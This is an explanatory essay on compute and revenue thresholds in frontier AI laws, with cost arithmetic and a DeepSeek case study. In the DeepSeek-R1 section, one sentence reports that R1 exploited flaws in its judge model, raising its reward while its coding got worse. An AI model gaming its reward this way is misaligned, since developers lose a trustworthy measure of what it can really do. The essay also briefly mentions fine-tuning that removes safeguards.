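# Exempting small AI developers when capable models can be trained cheaply

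## The argument against exempting small developers

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence put their heaviest duties, such as risk assessments and incident reports, on a small number of developers selected by size. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compares the main thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 and add a test of $500 million in annual revenue. Developers below these thresholds have lighter duties or none. A size-based exemption is a rule that frees a developer or model from duties because its revenue, training cost or training compute is below a threshold.

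Thresholds like these are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, cites the US Fair Labor Standards Act, whose record-keeping rules exempt businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue. Legislators exempt small AI firms because compliance costs are hardest on firms with little money and few staff; a California State Assembly committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Legislators also assume that the biggest spenders build the most dangerous models, so exempting everyone else reduces safety only slightly.

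California's legislature recorded a doubt about that second reason in the law itself. In the opening findings of California SB 53 (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature states that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It later adds that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Critics of size-based exemptions think they already do. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported very low training costs for strong models in 2024 and 2025, and to distillation, in which a student model is trained on a stronger teacher model's outputs for far less than the teacher cost. They also cite algorithmic efficiency, the steady fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability.

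### Training compute and what it costs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. This total is different from the speed of a chip, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take more than 50,000 such chips.

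Outsiders can estimate the total without seeing the chips at all. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to its methods, gives the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP, and training one with 300 billion parameters on 56 trillion tokens takes about 10^26.

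Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and for these the rule counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below the European threshold. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three and its "likely" ones to within a factor of ten, which is as large as the difference between the European and American thresholds.

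The dollar cost follows from the speed of a chip and its rent. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of the peak. That gives about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At $2 an hour:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $14 million

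A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, ten times as much as a run of 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish the smaller run in a month and the larger one in nearly ten months.

Two dollars an hour is now a low estimate for renting an H100. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In mid-October 2026, transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The latest reading was $2.95 on 28 November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

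| H100 price per hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $12 million | $118 million |
| $2.00 (assumed above) | $14 million | $139 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $16 million | $163 million |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $19 million | $190 million |
| $2.95 (implied price, November 2026) | $20 million | $205 million |

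So $20 million and $200 million are better round figures for the end of 2026. Newer chips do not clearly lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 for this work, but it rents for $9.52 an hour, more than three times the H100's price. The totals cover only the chips for one successful run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments.

Training runs of 10^25 FLOP are no longer rare. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above that level, from 12 developers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens more within months. Far fewer models exceed 10^26. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user backslashN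 (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, which California's statute also counts. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows Anthropic's very largest models to exceed 10^26, and he thinks they probably do.

### Four meanings of "small"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "small", which can describe a company, a training bill, an amount of compute or a number of parameters. A revenue test, like California's $500 million threshold, measures the whole company. A cost test measures spending on training one model; SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set one at $100 million. A compute threshold applies a law's duties to models trained with more than a given amount of compute. The parameter count matters mostly after training, because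 it determines what hardware can run the model.

Training runs that use more compute usually cost more, which is why Heim and Koessler list "cost-tracking" among the advantages of compute thresholds. Such a threshold exempts poorly resourced developers without anyone having to inspect their accounts. But the cost of the same amount of compute can change. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of an identical training run rose by almost 40 per cent, enough to push some runs over a fixed dollar threshold with no change in the model.

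Company size is the least reliable measure of whether a model is dangerous. a16z, a venture capital firm with many AI startups in its portfolio, argues in *To help AI startups compete use revenue based thresholds* that small teams build costly models, so tests of cost or compute can catch firms that legislators meant to spare. It proposes a revenue test instead. But a laboratory with billions in investment and no product has almost no revenue, so a revenue test would count it as small even while it trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic, by contrast, is a very large company with many models below the compute threshold. The claim that small developers build dangerous models is therefore separate from the claim that models trained with little compute are dangerous, and evidence for one may not support the other.

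### Capable and dangerous

More compute reliably lowers a model's "loss", its error in predicting text. Capability, meaning success at real tasks, tends to rise as loss falls, but less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites early versions of GPT-3, which could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which their scores jumped. Capability is in turn an imperfect guide to danger. A model can draft contracts and write good software without being much help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, and a narrow biological model trained with little compute might be more worrying. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities" and an even cruder one for risk.

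Developers test for danger directly with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could materially help with mass harm, for example through biology or cyberattacks, or act outside its developer's control. If a model does show such capabilities, the expected harm still depends on its safeguards, who can get hold of it and what they could do without it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk reflects the last of these factors by excluding information that is already public in substantially similar form. Safeguards matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because anyone who downloads such a model can also remove them.

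A near-frontier model is one whose measured abilities at release are no more than about a year behind those of the best public models. If such a model was cheap to train, that is good evidence that capable models have become cheap to train, but weaker evidence about how dangerous they are.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument against size-based exemptions has five premises:

1. Size lines leave some models without duties, or with only minor ones. These are uncovered models.
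2. A model can reach dangerous capability while staying below those lines.
3. Developers will in fact build such models below the lines.
4. Leaving these models uncovered adds risk that the duties would have reduced.
5. Another trigger would catch them at a cost that small firms can bear.

If all five hold, legislators should replace size-based exemptions or add something to them.

The first premise can be checked in the statutes, and the California bill came to fit it more closely as it advanced. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

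The falling compute needed to reach a given capability supports the critics' second point. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years, so a fixed threshold will cover less of its intended target each year. Distillation may weaken thresholds faster. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes a "distillation loophole", in which a developer counts the compute for the student model but not for the teacher. LawAI, which published the article on thresholds, also lists distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete, but it still prefers them, combined with other measures, to tests based on the developer.

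The third premise is about what developers will do. A developer could build a dangerous model for $15 million, but that does not mean anyone will, and most small firms have better commercial reasons to adapt an existing model to a narrow task. Heim and Koessler also doubt that developers can easily stay below a threshold on purpose, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Kaplan's disclosure shows that frontier models below 10^26 FLOP exist, but one of the largest developers in the world built them, so it does not show what small developers will do.

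Supporters of the argument tend to say little about the fourth premise, which contains two claims. The first is that the uncovered model adds risk, but it may add very little if an equally capable model is already freely available. The second is that legal duties would have reduced that risk. However, a duty to publish a safety framework does not by itself make a model safer, and a state law may be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. There is also a case for tolerating a gap in coverage, because if the largest developers reach each dangerous capability first, under supervision, everyone else has some time to prepare defences before cheaper copies appear. The benefit depends on how long that delay lasts.

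People who worry about small firms object most strongly to the fifth premise. The obvious replacement for a size line is a capability trigger, a rule that starts duties when a model shows specified abilities, whatever its size or cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that somebody would have to run slow, expensive evaluations on every new model, and that startups would suffer more than under a compute threshold that exempts them altogether. Timing is also a problem, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can test abilities only once there is a model to test. A two-stage test might avoid the expense by using a cheap first filter, such as compute or a benchmark score, and fully testing only the models it flags. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this, with compute as the filter. But a compute filter set too high would miss the cheap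 models that worry critics of the exemption. If no affordable trigger catches those models, the first four premises could all be true and the exemption might still be the best rule available.

A law can set one threshold for the developer and another for the model, which gives four cases. The cells are empty here because the duties and the danger in each case depend on the statutes and on evidence about particular models.

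| | Model above the compute threshold | Model below the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Large developer** | | |
| **Small developer** | | |

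## How current laws decide who is covered

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most advanced AI models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the think tank AEI. As of December 2026, only California's is in force; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, a bill in Congress would displace the state laws, and six large companies have joined a voluntary accord with the White House. Whether these texts leave some models uncovered depends on their definitions, in which a few words matter as much as the numerical thresholds.

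### California's two tiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Three definitions in the text that AGORA reproduces decide who owes what:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
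- A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

SB 53's definitions build on one another, so a company that has never started a training run above 10^26 FLOP cannot be a large frontier developer, however much it earns. The law also covers only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. A specialised model of proteins or viruses therefore falls outside it at any size.

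An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A large technology company's revenue therefore counts toward the total for a startup it owns, but may not count if it holds only a large minority stake. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a laboratory whose sales pass $500 million in March does not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

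Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns danger, and most developers could copy them from a product page. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

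Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how they test for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, reduce that risk, protect the model's parameters from theft and manage risks from using the model internally. They must review the framework every year and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

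The statute requires an account of dangerous capabilities only from companies that meet both criteria, and it lets them decide what their capability tests cover. Its only sentence on models below the compute threshold encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. That sentence does not apply to companies without a frontier model.

### How California arrived at those lines

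SB 53 succeeds a much stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, a means of shutting the model down, risk assessments, reasonable safeguards and outside audits. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to supervise.

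Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that safety protocols were needed but wanted a law that was based on evidence about where the technology was going and could keep pace with it. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted. He then convened a working group, whose report SB 53 was meant to implement. SB 53 still kept a size threshold, but it dropped most of the duties that meeting the threshold would have triggered under SB 1047.

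In July 2025, SB 53 still defined a "large developer" only by training compute, as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large developer's duties also covered its other foundation models, and it had to explain which of these, if any, it had left out of its safety protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. The committee then proposed the $100 million revenue test and outside audits starting in 2030.

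A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for the 11 September hearing, listed many concessions to opponents. The revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, the bill no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold, and the Attorney General could no longer adjust who counted as a covered developer. The bill had also dropped its audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

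The exclusion of everything below 10^26 FLOP was the most important of these changes for cheap models. July's text would have required a company that had once passed the threshold to account for its smaller models too, but the enacted text covers only models that pass the threshold themselves. Read literally, SB 53 therefore requires no framework or transparency report for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which Kaplan put below 10^26 operations. July's text probably would have covered them.

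Under the committee's July amendment, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would not have been a "large developer" and would have had no obligations. The final law raised the revenue line but gives every frontier developer the lighter duties. A startup with a model above the threshold gained a few obligations in September, while a company with $300 million in revenue lost most of its own.

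Critics of size-based exemptions also lost less than they might think when the Attorney General's power was removed, because the July text already barred the Attorney General from bringing in poorly resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, without new legislation. If the Attorney General concluded that such developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly report this to the legislature and propose a change. Under the enacted law, the California Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations, which only the legislature can act on.

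### New York's cost tests

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. The act had a spending test but no revenue test. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "the compute cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". It defined a "large developer" as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models.

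Compute cost meant the developer's reasonable assessment of what the final training run would cost at average published US cloud prices on the day training began. Under this method, a developer can't escape the law by negotiating a discount or owning its chips.

At recent prices, the cost test made no difference, because any model above the compute threshold would also have exceeded the cost threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100 hours, so it costs more than $100 million whenever an hour costs more than $1.44. At the $2.95 that EconoTimes gave for late November 2026, the run costs about $205 million. If the price of computing fell by slightly more than half, the cost test would begin to exempt models just above 10^26 FLOP, even though their capabilities had not changed.

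The original duties were also much heavier. A large developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

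Very little of this survived. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the act before signing it on 19 December 2025, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final scope follows California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains, and no longer includes the cost tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that $500 million in revenue now defines a large frontier developer, and that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

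The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions nearly word for word but makes some requirements stricter. Frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Large frontier developers must also file an ownership statement and help pay for a new supervisory office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can ask for additional reports, but the act gives it no express power to change the definitions. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

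The penalty clause weakens the lower tier considerably. The attorney general can seek civil penalties when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, but the clause does not mention other frontier developers. A startup with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP must publish its transparency report, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Under the original version, the same startup would have been a large developer, because it would have spent well over $100 million on the training run, and it would have had to meet all the requirements.

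### Illinois adds audits, not developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue test, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that three matching state laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

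Illinois goes further than the others in checking the companies it covers. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework starts on the same date, a year after the rest of the act takes effect.

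None of that changes which companies the laws cover. An audit catches a large company that breaks its promises, but it doesn't affect a company that was never required to make any. In this respect, the state laws have become more alike, but they are no closer to covering cheaply trained models.

### The European Union's lower line

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. A training run at the European threshold costs only about $20 million, so the AI Act reaches companies that California's law does not cover. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

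A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks the capabilities that would justify it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The Act generally requires providers of smaller general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source releases. As with the seven items in California's transparency report, a reader could learn little from these documents about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

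EU law bases its exemptions more on the model than on the size of the company. A ten-person firm that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same basic duties as Google, while a large company whose models stay below that threshold has only the general duties.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents the bill as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act framework. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

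The bill keeps 10^26 operations as the entry point and adds three tiers above it, or rather one basic tier with two higher ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the figures, which cover a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

- Every **frontier developer** publishes transparency reports and reports critical safety incidents.
- A **large frontier developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, also needs a published framework, a yearly audit and a federal registration.
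- A **very large frontier developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also let a licensed outside body assess whether its precautions are adequate.

The middle tier's spending threshold is high, at $1 billion. A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $410 million, so a startup could train two such models and stay below the threshold if it spent less than $180 million on everything else.

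The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency power applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if that model were just as dangerous.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The official must take account of improvements in algorithmic efficiency when raising the thresholds. This is odd, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is, if anything, a reason to lower the compute threshold.

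The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Its sponsors aim this clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is less clear whether the clause would also stop states from regulating models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, since a court might read "frontier AI" to mean only the models the bill covers. If courts read the term more broadly, the bill would leave cheaply trained models uncovered and stop states from covering them.

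The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. It has no thresholds for deciding who takes part, and covers developers of any size only if they choose to join. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

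### Why "and" and "or" matter

Two laws with the same numerical thresholds can cover very different groups of developers, depending on whether the thresholds are joined by "and" or "or". Adding a test with "and" can only shrink a law's coverage, since a developer who fails either test isn't covered, while adding one with "or" can only widen it.

The FRONTIER Act defines a large frontier developer as a company that "both" earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion, spent $3 billion on research and training, and sold nothing would fall into the lowest tier, despite spending three times the threshold. If meeting either test were enough, the laboratory would need a safety framework and an annual audit.

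New York's original act included an alternative test that counted certain distilled models as frontier models at a cost of only $5 million. But the developer of such a model had no duties unless it had also spent more than $100 million on training frontier models.

In California, developers have duties only if they pass a compute threshold, and those with high revenue have more duties. A legislator who wanted wider coverage might propose applying the full duties to foundation models when either training passes 10^26 FLOP or the developer's revenue passes $500 million. This would cover a large laboratory's cheaper models, including many of Anthropic's, as well as a bank or supermarket chain that trained a modest language model for customer service. But it would still miss a small company with a cheap, capable model, because that company would be below both thresholds.

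### Four developers under each law

Four hypothetical developers illustrate the differences. The first is a large firm with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is a startup with $20 million in revenue, less than $1 billion in AI spending and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The third is another startup, which trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP for about $6 million. The fourth spends about $200,000 on 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that another developer trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

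In the table, "full" means the heaviest safety duties the law had for that kind of developer, and "light" means basic transparency and incident reports. Each entry covers only the model described, so the large firm may have duties for other models.

| Law and status | Large firm, 5 × 10^25 | Startup, 2 × 10^26 | Startup, 3 × 10^24 | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | None | Light | None | None |
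| New York RAISE Act as first passed (replaced) | None | Full | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | None | Light | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | None | Light | None | Probably none |
| EU AI Act (applies now) | Full | Full | General-purpose duties only | Probably none |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None | Light, plus emergency orders | None | Probably none |

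The first premise of the argument against size-based exemptions is correct. Every American text in the table imposes no duties for at least two of the four models, and usually for three. EU law covers the large firm's model but requires little of the startup that spent $6 million.

The compute threshold decides most of these outcomes. The revenue test gets more attention in legislative debates, perhaps because it seems to help startups, but in the current state laws it only moves the startup with 2 × 10^26 FLOP from full duties to light ones. If California abolished its revenue test, the other three columns would not change. The 10^26 threshold therefore matters more for cheaply trained models, but even lowering it to Europe's 10^25 would not cover a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

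Under California's rules, the fine-tuner's finished model is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run and the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP. But the fine-tuner is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the fine-tuner used less than a thousandth of it. New York's amended act has the same wording. The engrossed Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act are worded more loosely, referring to a person or entity that trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the specification. A court would probably reach the same result under that wording, but a regulator could argue that the original run counts towards the fine-tuner's total.

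In Europe, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The hypothetical firm uses far less than that. Such rules are reasonable because thousands of companies adapt open-weight models for harmless purposes and could not repeat the original developer's safety work. But the same rules apply to a firm that fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards. In California and New York, the finished model would be a frontier model, but no frontier developer would be responsible for the change.

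## How near-frontier capability becomes cheap

The hypothetical startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP for about $6 million has a real counterpart. DeepSeek released a model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to work out its training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With Epoch AI's rule:

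6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final fine-tuning took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. At the H100 rental price in late November 2026, the same hours would cost about $8.2 million.

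These figures are consistent with each other. Dividing the operations by the hours of the main run gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, which is normal for a large training run. Anyone can confirm the parameter count by downloading the model, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens and hours. The $5.576 million covers only one training run and leaves out earlier research and test runs, so the company spent much more in total.

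### What made the run cheap

The largest saving in compute came from the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary "dense" network, every parameter helps to process every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 blocks called experts, and a small router picks eight of them for each token, plus one shared expert that always runs. Each token therefore uses only about an eighteenth of the model's parameters (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). A dense model of the same size, 671 billion parameters, would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, six times the European threshold. The real saving is smaller than eighteenfold, because that dense model would probably have been more capable than V3.

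Spreading tokens evenly across experts is difficult. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert a small bias that affects only which experts the router chooses. The bias goes down when an expert receives too many tokens and up when it receives too few.

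DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but in theory double a chip's speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can ruin the precision of all the numbers scaled with it. To limit the errors, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups and regularly moved the running totals to 32-bit precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

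Training at low precision reduces cost but not the FLOP count, since an 8-bit multiplication is still one operation. It could bring a model below a cost threshold, like the one in New York's original act, but it doesn't affect whether the model meets a compute threshold.

V3's compressed attention mostly saves money after training. To write each new token, a language model uses stored data about all the earlier ones, and in a long text this data takes up a lot of memory. V3 compresses it into a short vector for each token. The technical report says this mainly makes the finished model efficient to run. This efficiency became important a month later, when DeepSeek released a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

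### Reasoning for another $294,000

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is V3's base model with further training in step-by-step reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked each one, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. The training algorithm scored each answer relative to the others in its group:

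advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The usual method needs a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. Using the group's average instead saves the computing resources that network would need.

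R1-Zero was trained without examples of human reasoning, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 with a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples.

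R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 and R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour this comes to $294,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of V3. The whole sequence, from raw text to a reasoning model, therefore cost about $5.9 million in chip time. The results, in per cent, were close to those of OpenAI's o1, which had come out five weeks earlier:

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
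|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but scored far lower on factual questions, and it did no better on software repairs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training in reasoning. Reinforcement learning is cheap and effective where a program can check the answer. For open-ended tasks such as writing, DeepSeek needed another model to judge the answers, and in one experiment R1 learned to exploit the judge's flaws, so its reward kept rising while its programming results got worse. A developer can't assume that the same cheap method would teach a model skills that no program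 can check, such as laboratory skills.

DeepSeek's costs were also low partly because it benefited from other models. The released version of V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of fine-tuning in V3's cost table are too few to include training that R1 model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add any deliberately.

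### Distillation

A developer who can only buy answers from a teacher model can still train a student model on them. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the conclusion.

Guo and colleagues did this with the 800,000 samples they had made for R1. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which they had kept only the correct answers. They fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They went through the data two or three times and used no reinforcement learning.

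The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the full set was about 4.3 billion tokens long. For the student with 32 billion parameters, three passes would take:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

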